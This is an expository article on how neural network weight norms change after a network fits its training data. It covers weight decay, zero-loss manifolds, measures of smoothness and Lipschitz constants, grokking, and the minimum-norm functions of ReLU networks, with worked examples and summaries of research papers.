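# Weight norms after a neural network has fitted its training data, and whether they make its function smoother

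## Weights, slopes and what happens once the training data are fitted

The weight norm of a neural network measures the overall size of its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. It is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The norm keeps changing after the network has fitted its training data. Weight decay, a standard part of training, shrinks it, while the loss functions common in classification increase it. Some researchers think these later changes make the network's function smoother, meaning that its output changes more gently as its input changes, and that smoother functions do better on new data. Neither claim is settled, partly because "smoother" has several meanings, and a function can become smoother in one sense but not in another.

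### A small network and its training

A neural network is made of units that each multiply their inputs by weights, add up the results and a further number called the bias, and pass the total through a fixed activation function. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) write this as σ(w·x + b), where x and w are the lists of inputs and weights, b is the bias and σ is the activation function. A popular choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

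In a feedforward network the units sit in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The last layer usually just forms weighted sums, with no activation function. So a network with one input, three hidden units and one output computes

f(x) = u₁·ReLU(v₁x + b₁) + u₂·ReLU(v₂x + b₂) + u₃·ReLU(v₃x + b₃) + c.

It has ten parameters (weights and biases), and its graph consists of connected straight segments with at most three kinks, the points where the slope changes. Larger ReLU networks also compute piecewise linear functions, but with many more pieces and in many more dimensions.

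Training needs a set of examples, each with an input and the right output, and a loss function that scores the network's error on them. Squared loss, for instance, is the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. Gradient descent then repeats one step many times. It works out how much the loss would rise for a small increase in each parameter (the gradient) and moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

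θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

θ stands for all the parameters, L for the training loss and η for the step size, or learning rate. In practice most people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, or Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each parameter.

Interpolation means that the network fits every training example, with zero or near-zero training error. It does not guarantee generalisation, which is good performance on new examples from the same source. If the error on new data is much larger than the error on the training data, the network has overfitted. Classical theory bounds the gap between the two errors roughly by the number of parameters relative to the number of examples. Petersen and Zech point out that these bounds are void for networks with more parameters than examples, which include many successful ones. Something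 other than the parameter count must therefore distinguish the good interpolating functions from the bad ones, and the size of the weights is an obvious candidate. Generalisation can also appear long after the network has fitted the training data, a phenomenon called grokking.

### Why the weights can still move

Each training example imposes one equation on the parameters, which requires the network's output at that input to equal the given answer. When there are fewer equations than parameters, the solutions normally form continuous families. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) shows that if a network has n parameters and d training examples, with n larger than d, the parameter settings with zero loss, if any exist, form a smooth surface of dimension n − d, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. The paper also shows that such settings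 exist for feedforward networks with a smoothed ReLU when the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples. The three-unit network above has ten parameters, so with three training examples and a smoothed ReLU its perfect fits form a seven-dimensional surface.

The zero-loss manifold is the connected set of weight settings that fit the data exactly. It has fewer dimensions when the network has several outputs, because each example then imposes one equation per output. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) states the theorem for networks with several outputs. The theorem assumes a smooth activation function and a loss that can reach zero, so it does not strictly cover ReLU classifiers, which provide much of the evidence on weight norms.

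Under squared loss, plain gradient descent stops when it reaches the manifold, because the gradient there is zero. Any further influence on the updates, such as weight decay, can still move the weights along the manifold. This barely affects the outputs at the training points, but it can change the function between and beyond them.

Classification works differently because its usual loss, cross-entropy, never reaches zero. A classifier gives each class a score, converts the scores into probabilities and predicts the class with the highest. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. With two classes, and a correct score that exceeds the wrong one by m, it equals ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). That is 0.69 when the scores tie, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, remark that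 perfect training accuracy therefore does not mean zero loss. Gradient descent can keep reducing the loss by widening the score gaps on examples that are already classified correctly.

The easiest way to widen all the gaps is to enlarge the weights. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number c multiplies its output by c to the power L, for some fixed L. Deep ReLU networks without biases are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers. If a three-layer network of this kind already classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its weights makes every score eight times as large. An example with a gap of 2 then has a gap of 16, and its loss falls from 0.13 to about one ten-millionth. The doubling leaves the predicted class unchanged for every possible input but makes every slope of the score function eight times as steep. Whether the network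 has become "less smooth" therefore depends on whether the term refers to its scores or its decisions, an ambiguity found in much of the literature on classifiers.

### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at each training step, in proportion to its size. With a coefficient λ, the update becomes

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ).

Some papers, including *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017), write the shrinking factor as 1 − λ, so coefficients from different papers are not always comparable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as typical for training language models. At a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay then removes one ten-thousandth of every weight at each step. If the loss gradient were zero throughout, the weights would halve in about 6,900 steps. Long training runs have enough steps for this shrinkage to matter.

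Adding an L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², to the loss produces the same updates as weight decay under plain SGD. The two differ under Adam, which divides the penalty's gradient by the typical size of each weight's past gradients, so weights with large gradients shrink less. AdamW, the decoupled version, applies the decay without that division and so shrinks all weights at the same rate.

Loshchilov and Hutter found that decoupling weight decay reduced Adam's test error on image classification by about 15% in relative terms, so the details of decay can affect generalisation. They compared test errors and not slopes, so the result does not show that smoother functions were the reason.

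### Measures of smoothness

For a function of one variable, the local slope is the size of the derivative. A network with many inputs and outputs has a matrix of derivatives at each point, called the input Jacobian. The local slope is the norm of this matrix, which is the largest factor by which the network magnifies a tiny change in the input. Researchers usually measure it at the training points and report either the average or the maximum.

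The average slope can hide rare steep places. If 999 points have slope 1 and one has slope 1,000, the average is about 2. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, warn that the average can be far below the maximum and cannot by itself support claims about the steepest part of a function. The maximum over the training points can also miss steep places, since a function could be nearly flat at every training point and jump in between.

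Khromov and Singh tested how closely the steepest slope at the training points matches the steepest slope anywhere in the input region. They first used a toy problem with two inputs and three classes, small enough to sample densely. The steepest slope at a training point was 136, and the steepest among a million points across the whole region was 144. They attribute the small gap to slopes peaking near the boundary between classes, close to some of the training points. For ResNet18, an image classifier, they blended the 1,000 training images with the steepest slopes into new inputs, and slopes rose by less than a factor of two. This is fairly reassuring about the region around the data, but blends of training images are a small part of all possible images. For the full ImageNet training set of about 1.2 million images, they estimate that measuring the maximum slope at one moment in training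 takes almost as much computation as the entire training run, so they used subsets.

The Lipschitz constant is the largest local slope anywhere in the function's domain. If two inputs are a distance r apart, the outputs differ by at most r times the constant. But its value depends only on the steepest spot, even if that spot is among inputs that never occur. In their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) report that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Some networks have no finite constant. Self-attention, the core operation of the transformers behind large language models, can become steeper without limit as its inputs grow, so it has a Lipschitz constant only over a restricted set of inputs.

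A common substitute is an upper bound. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the ReLU never stretches anything, so a feedforward ReLU network cannot be steeper than the product of its layers' spectral norms. Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, and a layer's spectral norm is never larger than the square root of that sum over its own weights. Shrinking all the weights enough therefore lowers the bound.

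The product of spectral norms can be a very loose upper bound on a network's steepest slope. In the toy problem the product was 389, while the true steepest slope was about 144. For ResNet50, a deeper image classifier trained on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh found that the bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the steepest slope they measured. With a gap that large, the product can fall a long way while the function stays just as steep or even gets steeper. Evidence that weight decay lowers the product is therefore weak evidence about slopes, at least in deep networks.

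Roughness can also be measured by how often the slope changes and by how much. For a ReLU network, this means counting the kinks and measuring the change in slope across each one. Measures of slope alone can miss this kind of roughness completely. A zigzag whose segments all have slope 1 or −1 has a maximum slope of 1 no matter how many teeth it has, while a steep straight line has a large maximum slope but no kinks. Counting kinks without measuring their size gives a barely visible bend the same weight as a sharp corner.

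The number of linear pieces is harder to interpret in deeper networks. Petersen and Zech show that it can grow exponentially with the number of layers. With random biases, however, the expected number of pieces along a line grows only about linearly with depth, as long as the slopes inside the network stay bounded. Their upper bound on this expected number also rises with those internal slopes, so gentler slopes and fewer kinks may go together in such networks, but the result does not cover trained biases.

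### One unit, worked through

A single hidden unit is enough to show how weights, slopes and kinks relate. Let

f(x) = u·ReLU(vx + b), with u and v positive.

The function is zero until vx + b becomes positive, at x = −b/v, and then rises with slope uv. If u = v = 2 and b = −2, the slope is 4 and the kink is at x = 1.

Halving all three numbers, to u = v = 1 and b = −1, reduces the slope from 4 to 1 and leaves the kink at x = 1. The network is homogeneous with L = 2, so halving its parameters divides its output by four. The effect is stronger in deeper networks. In a homogeneous network with ten layers, reducing every weight by 10% cuts all slopes by about 65%.

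Next take u = 4, v = 1 and b = −1. The slope is still 4 and the kink is still at x = 1, so the function is unchanged, but u² + v² has risen from 8 to 17. When u is positive, the function depends only on the products uv and ub, and both stay the same if v and b are multiplied by any positive number and u is divided by it. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) uses the same one-unit network to illustrate this symmetry. The same holds for every hidden unit in a deep ReLU network. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α does not change the network's function (*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, 2026).

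So the weight norm alone does not determine the function, but it does limit how steep the function can be. Since u² + v² is at least 2uv, the slope of this unit cannot exceed half of u² + v². A small norm guarantees a gentle slope, but the slope can be steep or gentle when the norm is large. A rise in the norm during training therefore does not by itself show that the function has become steeper.

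The same symmetry affects the product of spectral norms. Two identical units, each with u = v = 1 and no bias, together have slope 2 for positive x, and the product of the two layers' spectral norms is also 2. Multiplying the first unit's v by 10 and dividing its u by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises the product to 10.1. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) discusses a related problem, how far a network's output can move when its parameters change, and argues that a good bound should be unaffected by such rescaling.

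Biases mostly determine where the kinks are. With u = v = 2, changing b from −2 to −4 moves the kink from x = 1 to x = 2 and leaves the slope and u² + v² unchanged. Whether decay applies to the biases therefore affects the kinks' positions. Starting from u = v = 2 and b = −2, halving only u and v moves the kink to x = 2, whereas halving all three leaves it at x = 1.

The training data limit how much smoothing is possible. Suppose the examples are f(1) = 0 and f(2) = 4. The original unit fits both, but the halved unit gives f(2) = 1 and does not. Any continuous function through those two points must have a slope of at least 4 somewhere between them. After interpolation, weight decay can therefore only remove steepness or kinks that the data do not require, and cannot simply scale a regression function down. A classifier has more freedom, because shrinking all its scores by the same factor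 does not change its decisions.

Two settings of the weights that give the same function need not train in the same way. Lebeurrier and colleagues stress that gradient descent does not respect the rescaling symmetry, and the one-unit network shows why. Suppose the target for a new example at x = 2 differs slightly from the network's output of 4. For the same small step size, one gradient step changes the slope 2.75 times as much at u = 4, v = 1, b = −1 as at u = v = 2, b = −2. The sizes of the weights thus affect both the function and how fast it changes during training, and an experiment that alters the norm will often alter both.

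### Four views of late training

Researchers have developed four main accounts of what the weights do after the fit and how this affects the function:

- Weight decay smooths the function by sliding the weights along the zero-loss manifold towards smaller norms, a drift that Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove for very small decay, though their theorem does not imply lower test error.
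- In classifiers without decay the weights keep growing, and what matters is their direction, which Lyu and Li show tends to improve the gap between right and wrong scores relative to the size of the weights.
- The step size and the noise in the gradients limit slopes, because training cannot settle where the loss curves too sharply, whether or not there is any decay.
- Decay works mainly by controlling the speed of learning, since it affects how far each update turns the weights, and *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) suggests that AdamW may owe its advantage to balancing this turning across the network.

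## How weight decay shrinks the weights while keeping the fit

On the first of the four views, weight decay helps after interpolation, by slowly moving the weights along the zero-loss manifold towards smaller norms. A model with two weights can show how this works.

### Two weights and one training example

Suppose the model f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on one example, with input (1, 1) and answer 2. The loss is half the squared error, so the zero-loss manifold is the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. Training starts at (w₁, w₂) = (3, 0).

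Both inputs are 1, so the loss gradient is the same for both weights and always changes them by equal amounts. Their sum must fall from 3 to 2, so each weight falls by 0.5 and the fast phase ends at (2.5, −0.5). The error shrinks as e^(−2t), where t is training time (the number of steps multiplied by the step size). By t = 5, the error is below one ten-thousandth of its initial value.

Without decay, training would stop there. Decay adds a pull of −λ times each weight, which at this point is −λ(2.5, −0.5). This pull has two parts, −λ(1, 1) across the line and −λ(1.5, −1.5) along it. The part across the line lowers w₁ + w₂, but the loss gradient opposes it once the sum drops below 2, and with λ = 0.001 they balance at a sum of 1.999. The loss gradient does not oppose the part along the line, because moving that way leaves the output for the input (1, 1) unchanged. This second part is the projection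 of the pull onto the manifold, here the line, and it moves the weights in the slow phase.

The weights move towards (1, 1), the point on the line nearest the origin, and their distance from that point shrinks as e^(−λt). With λ = 0.001, the distance halves every 693 units of time, so the slow phase is about 2,000 times slower than the fast one.

A linear function has the same local slope everywhere, equal to the norm of (w₁, w₂). The slope falls from 2.55 to 1.41 during the slow phase, while the output at (1, 1) stays within about 0.001 of the right answer. No function of this form could fit the example with a smaller slope, since the output has to rise from 0 at the origin to 2 at a distance of 1.41. Individual weights need not shrink, though. The second weight goes from −0.5 through zero to 1, so it ends up larger in magnitude than it started.

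For a linear model with one output, applied directly to its inputs, the weight norm equals the local slope, so the first view is true of such models. It is much less obvious how far that view applies to networks with several layers.

### The two-phase theorem

Boursier and colleagues replace the line with the manifold of a general loss F. They study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero:

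dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw.

They prove two main results about what happens as λ goes to 0. Over any fixed stretch of time, the path with decay converges to the path without it, so training first heads for the solution it would have reached with no decay at all. The other result concerns much longer times, of the order of 1/λ. With s = λt, the path converges to the solution of

dw/ds = −P(w)w,

starting from the point where the undecayed path ends. P(w) is the projection onto the directions in which the manifold runs at w. Since w is the gradient of ½‖w‖², the equation describes gradient descent on the squared norm, restricted to the manifold. On a straight line the projection is the same everywhere. On a curved manifold the available directions change from point to point, and the projection changes with them.

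Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, independently reached the same conclusion and stresses that it is a stronger claim than "decay makes the norm fall", because the weights move in the direction that reduces the norm fastest among all those that keep the fit. The loss does not interfere because its gradient is almost perpendicular to the manifold when the weights are close to it. Musat proves that the cosine of the angle between the gradient and any direction along the manifold is at most a constant times the distance to the manifold.

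The outcome of a run therefore depends on when it stops. With λ = 0.001, stopping at t = 20 gives roughly the solution found without weight decay, while stopping at t = 20,000 gives one that also fits the training data but has a lower norm. The drift stops where no direction along the manifold reduces the norm further. On a curved manifold, this may be only a local minimum, so the theorem does not guarantee the smallest norm among all perfect fits.

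The proof needs three conditions. The loss must be three times differentiable, with some further regularity. The path without weight decay must stay bounded. The manifold must have the same dimension everywhere and contain no saddle points, and the loss must curve upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction leading away from it. This curvature ensures that gradient descent moves stray weights back towards the manifold.

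These conditions exclude much of ordinary deep learning. ReLU networks fail the smoothness condition. Classifiers that can separate their training classes perfectly fail the boundedness condition, because cross-entropy makes their weights grow without limit when they are trained without weight decay. The theorem also doesn't cover finite steps, random batches or Adam. Its manifold consists of points where the gradient of the loss is zero, but the loss itself is zero there only if training without weight decay reaches a perfect fit.

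The condition on the manifold can also fail at the perfect fit with the smallest norm. For example, if f(x) = uvx and a training example requires uv = 0, the perfect fits form two lines, u = 0 and v = 0, which cross at the origin, the point with the smallest norm. Musat proves that for smooth networks under squared loss, the zero-loss set has no such crossings for almost every choice of target outputs. But Boursier and colleagues point out that in some standard problems the points with the smallest norm may be degenerate, and they leave open whether training converges to them.

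The theorem also assumes nothing about where the examples come from, which is why it does not imply lower test error.

### Shrinking that leaves the function unchanged

The norm can also fall without changing the function. Let f(x) = uvx again, but with a training example that requires uv = 4, and suppose the fast phase ends at u = 8 and v = 0.5. Training on the loss alone would keep u² − v² constant, but decay shrinks it as e^(−2λt). The two weights therefore move toward u = v = 2. The norm falls by about 65%, from 8.02 to 2.83, while the function stays 4x.

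This is the rescaling symmetry of hidden ReLU units, except that weight decay moves the weights toward the balanced version. In a real network, the norm therefore falls partly through changes that flatten the function, as in the first example, and partly through changes that leave the function the same, as in the second.

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, separates the two kinds of movement mathematically. Some directions that leave all training outputs unchanged still change the output on other inputs from the same source, and Kim calls these directions the grokking subspace. The rest change the output on none of those inputs. In models that are linear in their parameters, only movement in the grokking subspace contributes to the slow late change in the error on new data. The direction along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 belongs to this subspace as long as new inputs can have x₁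 different from x₂, but the direction along the curve uv = 4 does not, because moving along it leaves every output unchanged.

For nonlinear networks, Kim's split holds only near a chosen reference point. Late in training, a network can develop new features, which changes which directions matter, and Kim says the theory does not explain this. The split is still a useful warning for experiments that a plot of the norm over time cannot show how much of the norm's fall changed the function.

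### Three experiments with a falling norm

Boursier and colleagues tested their account on a ReLU network, which the theorem does not cover. The network had one input, 100 hidden units and one output, and its target was a sum of three ReLU functions. They drew 10 training points between −2 and 2 and ran gradient descent for 10⁶ steps with λ = 0.001, applying decay to the biases as well as the weights. The initial weights were large, with variance 4.

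The training loss was close to zero by t = 1, but the function matched the target poorly between the 10 training points. The norm began to fall around t = 1,000, which is 1/λ, and the test loss later fell with it. By about t = 10⁵, the network was much closer to the target and still fitted the points. The plotted function had only a few kinks by then, which is consistent with theoretical work linking small norms to few kinks.

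This is good evidence that the two phases can occur in ReLU networks. It is weaker evidence about smoothness, since the researchers plotted the function at several times but did not report its slopes. The target was also favourable because it was a sum of three ReLUs, the kind of function that a drift towards few kinks would produce.

Their second experiment was on matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a table. The table was a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, so three patterns were enough to generate all its entries. They trained the model on half of the entries. The model was a product UVᵀ, where U and V had ten columns each, so it could represent up to ten patterns. The singular values of UVᵀ, which measure the strength of each pattern, quickly became large as the model fitted the known entries. From about t = 100, all but three began to shrink towards zero. The other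 three approached their true values, and by about t = 10⁴ the model had recovered the missing entries.

This happens because, for a fixed product UVᵀ, the smallest possible value of ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) is the sum of the product's singular values. Weights that drift towards smaller norms therefore also drift towards a small sum of singular values, which favours low-rank matrices. The theorem doesn't apply at degenerate points, which include low-rank matrices, so the experiment goes somewhat beyond what the theorem proves.

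In both cases decay made the solution simpler, but in different ways, and neither is the same as having a gentle slope. The third experiment shows this best. Its model was a weighted sum of sine and cosine waves in which each coefficient was a product of two weights, so small weights favoured functions made of few waves. The target was 1 + cos(3πx) + sin(10.5πx), which has a slope of about 33 at x = 0. After the norm had fallen, the model recovered this sparse but steep function from 12 points.

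### An equation for the first layer

The projected equation is exact in the limit but hard to use because it involves all the weights at once. Musat derives a more explicit equation for the first layer of a two-layer network. The key assumption is that the second layer adapts so quickly that it is always optimal for the current first layer.

Let X hold the training inputs, one per row, and Y the target outputs. W₁ is the matrix of first-layer weights, σ is the activation function, and H = σ(XW₁) holds the outputs of the hidden units. If there are more hidden units than examples, the smallest second layer that fits the data perfectly has squared norm Tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y), where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first layer then descends the total

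‖W₁‖² + Tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y).

With A = (HHᵀ)⁻¹, and up to a constant factor in speed, this gives

dW₁/dt = Xᵀ((AYYᵀAH) ⊙ σ′(XW₁)) − W₁,

where ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The last term is ordinary decay of the first layer. The other term changes the hidden units so that a smaller second layer can do the job. Decay of the second layer thus reshapes the features in the first, which is how a rule that only shrinks weights can lead a network to learn something new.

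In the example with uv = 4, for one hidden unit with a positive weight v, Musat's equation becomes dv/dt = 16/v³ − v. It correctly comes to rest at v = 2, but at v = 0.5 it gives a speed more than 250 times the true one. The second weight is 16 times as large as the first at that point and does not adapt quickly. Near balance, the speed is off by only a factor of about two. The equation therefore predicts where the first layer ends up better than how long it takes to get there.

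When Musat simulated the equation on modular addition, test accuracy stayed at chance level for the first 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. The training loss was exactly zero throughout, so a better fit to the training data cannot explain the improvement. The derivation covers only two-layer networks with squared loss.

### How long the slow phase takes

Under plain gradient descent, the distance left to travel along the manifold shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001 that is 100,000 steps. Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous update to each new one, can shorten this considerably. For models that are linear in their parameters, Kim derives the approximate number of steps needed to bring the remaining distance down from D to ε:

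(1 − β)/(ηλ) × ln(D/ε).

With a momentum coefficient of β = 0.9, the 100,000 steps fall to 10,000 if decay enters as an L2 penalty in the gradient, because momentum then accumulates it. If decay acts directly on the weights, as in the decoupled form that Kim analyses, the number stays at about 100,000, even though the two forms are equivalent under plain SGD. In a test on modular addition, the delay before generalisation was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ).

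A larger β speeds up the drift further, until the weights start to overshoot and oscillate. This happens because decay acts like a weak spring along the manifold and momentum gives the weights inertia. *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2026) shows that with β set at the boundary where oscillation begins, β = 1 − 2√(λη), the slow phase takes on the order of 1/√(λη) steps. With the numbers above, β is 0.994 and the slow phase takes a few hundred steps instead of 100,000. The proof treats the loss near the solution as quadratic, so it describes a short stretch of the manifold better than a long, curved one.

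Their training method first fits the data without decay, then switches on decay together with the critical amount of momentum. They compared it with Adam, AdamW, SGD and Muon, a newer optimiser, giving each the same training budget. On sparse parity, a synthetic task that often shows delayed generalisation, the method reached 89% test accuracy, against 70% for the best alternative. On another synthetic task it differed from Adam by only 0.2 percentage points. In classifying leukaemia samples from many measurements and few patients, it reached 80% against 57%. The leukaemia classifier was a linear model, in which a smaller norm does mean that the score changes more gradually as the inputs change.

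These comparisons show that the method can work very well when data are scarce, but they do not isolate the norm as the cause, because the method also changes the momentum and the timing of decay. The link between lower norms and better performance was weaker in two small language models, with 14 and 38 million parameters. Adam could reach lower norms than the new method and still do worse on held-out text, and switching to the second stage reduced the loss there only slightly.

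### When the drift helps on new data

The slow phase in the first example ends at f = x₁ + x₂. If that is the true rule, the model has learned addition from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Musat ran this experiment from a different starting point. The training loss was very low after about 10 steps, and the test loss took a few hundred steps to become that low.

But the training example fits the rule 2x₁ equally well. If that were the true rule, the right weights would be (2, 0), and the drift from (2.5, −0.5) to (1, 1) would pass through them. For new inputs whose coordinates are independent standard normals, the expected squared error would fall from 0.5 to 0 and then rise to 2, while the norm and the slope would fall the whole time. Kim's analysis of the error on new data therefore includes a condition on the gradient of that error at the end of the drift, which the rule x₁ + x₂ meets and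 the rule 2x₁ does not.

There is still a reason to expect the drift to help on average. A random starting point leaves the weights displaced along the manifold in a direction that has nothing to do with the true rule. Muscarnera and colleagues work this out for linear regression with p weights, n examples and independent normal inputs, where n is smaller than p and both are large. The expected squared error on a new example is the sum of a noise term and

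(1 − n/p)‖w*‖² + ‖displacement‖²,

where w* is the true set of weights and the displacement is the distance from the fit with the smallest norm. Decay removes the displacement term and leaves the other. With half as many examples as weights and no noise, the error after a complete drift is still half that of a model that always answers zero. Small weights remove the arbitrary part of the solution, but they do not supply the information that the data lack.

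*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that, in linear regression on fixed features with enough examples and features, the training error falls early, while the error on new data stays high long afterwards but eventually becomes small too. A small enough λ makes this delay arbitrarily long. Xu and colleagues note that Boursier and colleagues do not show that the undecayed solution generalises badly or that the decayed one generalises well, whereas their own theorem shows both. They also found a similar dependence on the training settings in experiments with nonlinear networks, but the proof covers only models that are linear in their weights.

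In *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) make the most direct attempt to link weight decay with smoothness in deep networks. They divide the input space into cells, one around each training input, and bound the error on new data by three terms: the error at the training inputs, how well each training answer represents the truth in its cell, and how much the network's output varies within the cells, which measures a kind of smoothness. Their analysis covers gradient descent with finite steps and many deep networks with smooth activation functions.

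They prove an upper bound on this variation. Its main part shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ηλ at each step, so it halves about every 35,000 steps with the values of η and λ used above. Three further terms do not shrink with it, and one of these is proportional to the size of the loss gradient divided by λ, which need not become small during the drift. At the end of the two-weight example, the loss gradient is close to −λ(1, 1) because it balances decay, so its size divided by λ is about 1.41 however small λ is. Some remainder of this kind is unavoidable, since a constant function could not fit varied data. But an upper bound with a fixed remainder does not show that the variation falls in any particular network.

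Wang and colleagues also give conditions under which this bound explains delayed generalisation. One is that the perfect fits separate the starting weights from the region around the origin, so that shrinking weights must pass close to a perfect fit. The line w₁ + w₂ = 2 separates (3, 0) from the origin, but a second independent training example reduces the line to a single point, which a path can go round. A manifold can divide the space of weights only if it has at most one dimension fewer than that space, so the condition will normally fail for real training sets. Its failure affects only the explanation of delayed generalisation, not the bound on variation.

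## Which functions the smallest weights compute

Once a network fits its training data perfectly, weight decay slowly moves it toward other perfect fits with smaller weight norms. Whether this also makes the function smoother depends on which functions small weights can compute. The answer is known exactly for networks with one input and one hidden layer, but much less is known about networks with many inputs or many layers.

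### The cheapest network for a given function

Many weight settings can compute the same function, so the useful quantity is the smallest norm among them. A function's representation cost is half the smallest squared weight norm of any network of a given type that computes it. In *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) derived this quantity for networks with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of as many ReLU units as needed. They left the biases out of the norm.

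A hidden unit u·ReLU(vx + b) adds (u² + v²)/2 to the penalty. This is at least |uv|, with equality when u and v have the same magnitude. Rescaling the unit can always make their magnitudes equal without changing the function, so in the network with the smallest penalty, every unit contributes exactly |uv|, which is also the size of the change in slope at the unit's kink.

For a piecewise linear function f, the integral ∫|f''| is the sum of the sizes of all its changes in slope. Units whose kinks coincide can partly cancel, so the total of |uv| over all units may be larger than ∫|f''| but never smaller. A second lower bound comes from the slopes at the far left and far right, f'(−∞) and f'(+∞). Units with positive v are active at the far right and units with negative v at the far left, so each unit adds its product uv to exactly one of these two slopes. Their sum is therefore the sum of all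 the products, and the cost cannot be less than its absolute value. Savarese and colleagues prove that the cheapest network attains the larger of the two bounds:

cost(f) = max( ∫|f''(x)| dx, |f'(−∞) + f'(+∞)| ).

The second term matters only for functions with a steep overall tilt and little bending. The line f(x) = 100x has no kinks, but a ReLU network needs 100·ReLU(x) − 100·ReLU(−x) to compute it, which gives a norm of 200. Much of the later theory adds a linear term, ax + c, whose weights do not count towards the norm. The second term then disappears, and the line has a norm of zero. So minimising the norm penalises the total change of slope, and slope itself only indirectly.

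Small weights still limit the slope. At any point, the slope is the sum of the products uv of the active units. So if |uv| summed over all units is 2, and there is no unpenalized linear term, the function is never steeper than 2.

### Two small data sets

Suppose the training examples are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The function that joins them with straight lines has slopes 1 and −1. Its slope changes by 2 in total and its end slopes cancel, so its minimum weight penalty is 2. A piecewise linear function that also passes through (0.5, 1) has slopes 2, 0 and −1, and its minimum penalty is 3. No function through the three training points can have a penalty below 2, because its slope must be at least 1 somewhere before x = 1 and at most −1 somewhere after it. The function with the smaller penalty has one fewer kink, and its steepest slope is half as large.

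For the examples (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), the straight-line interpolant has slopes 0, 1 and 2, with kinks at x = 1 and x = 2, so its slope changes by 2 in total. The function 2·ReLU(x − 1.5) also passes through all four points, and its slope changes by the same total, from 0 to 2 at a single kink. The two functions therefore have the same smallest weight norm, although at x = 1.5 the first gives 0.5 and the second gives 0. Every weighted average of the two also fits the data with that norm, so infinitely many functions tie for the smallest norm.

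*Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data* (Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues, 2020) describes all the solutions that minimise ∫|f''| and finds that such ties are much more common than single solutions. Savarese and colleagues also saw a tie in training when they fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 hidden units, using a regularisation coefficient of 0.00001. Both networks reached the smallest possible penalty, 4.35, but computed different functions. Ties like this can occur because ∫|f''| is the same whether a slope changes gradually or abruptly by the same total.

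Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, fully describes these solutions for networks with a free linear term and no penalty on biases. The solutions depend on which way the straight lines joining the data bend at each point. If the lines bend in opposite directions at two neighbouring points, or do not bend at one of them, every minimum-norm function is straight between those points. If the lines bend upwards at both points, the function can follow any convex path that stays below the line joining them and above the extensions of the lines on either side. In the four-point example, minimum-norm functions can therefore differ only between x = 1 and x = 2.

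Hanin also proves that none of these functions is steeper anywhere than the steepest line between neighbouring data points. Any function that fits the data must be at least that steep somewhere, so the smallest norm gives the smallest possible Lipschitz constant. This is the best theoretical support for the idea that small weights mean gentle slopes. The result also limits the error on new inputs. If the data come from a function with Lipschitz constant K, sampled at m evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, the error is at most 2K/m everywhere in that range. But the proof relies on the network having only one input variable, so that every new point has a data point on each side.

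### Decay on the biases

Whether weight decay includes the biases looks like a minor detail, but it can decide between tied functions. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, include the biases in the norm and allow a free linear term. They prove that the cost of any function with a finite Lipschitz constant is then

∫√(1 + x²)·|f''(x)| dx.

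A kink at position x now adds its change in slope multiplied by √(1 + x²) to the penalty. This is because a unit with v = 1 and a kink at x has bias −x, so the pair (1, −x) has length √(1 + x²). If the linear term is also penalized, a further term can appear for the straight part of the function. That term is zero for both functions in the four-point example, because each is a sum of ReLUs with no linear part.

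The two-kink function now has a penalty of √2 + √5, or about 3.65, and the one-kink function has a slightly smaller penalty of 2√3.25, or about 3.61, so the two are no longer tied.

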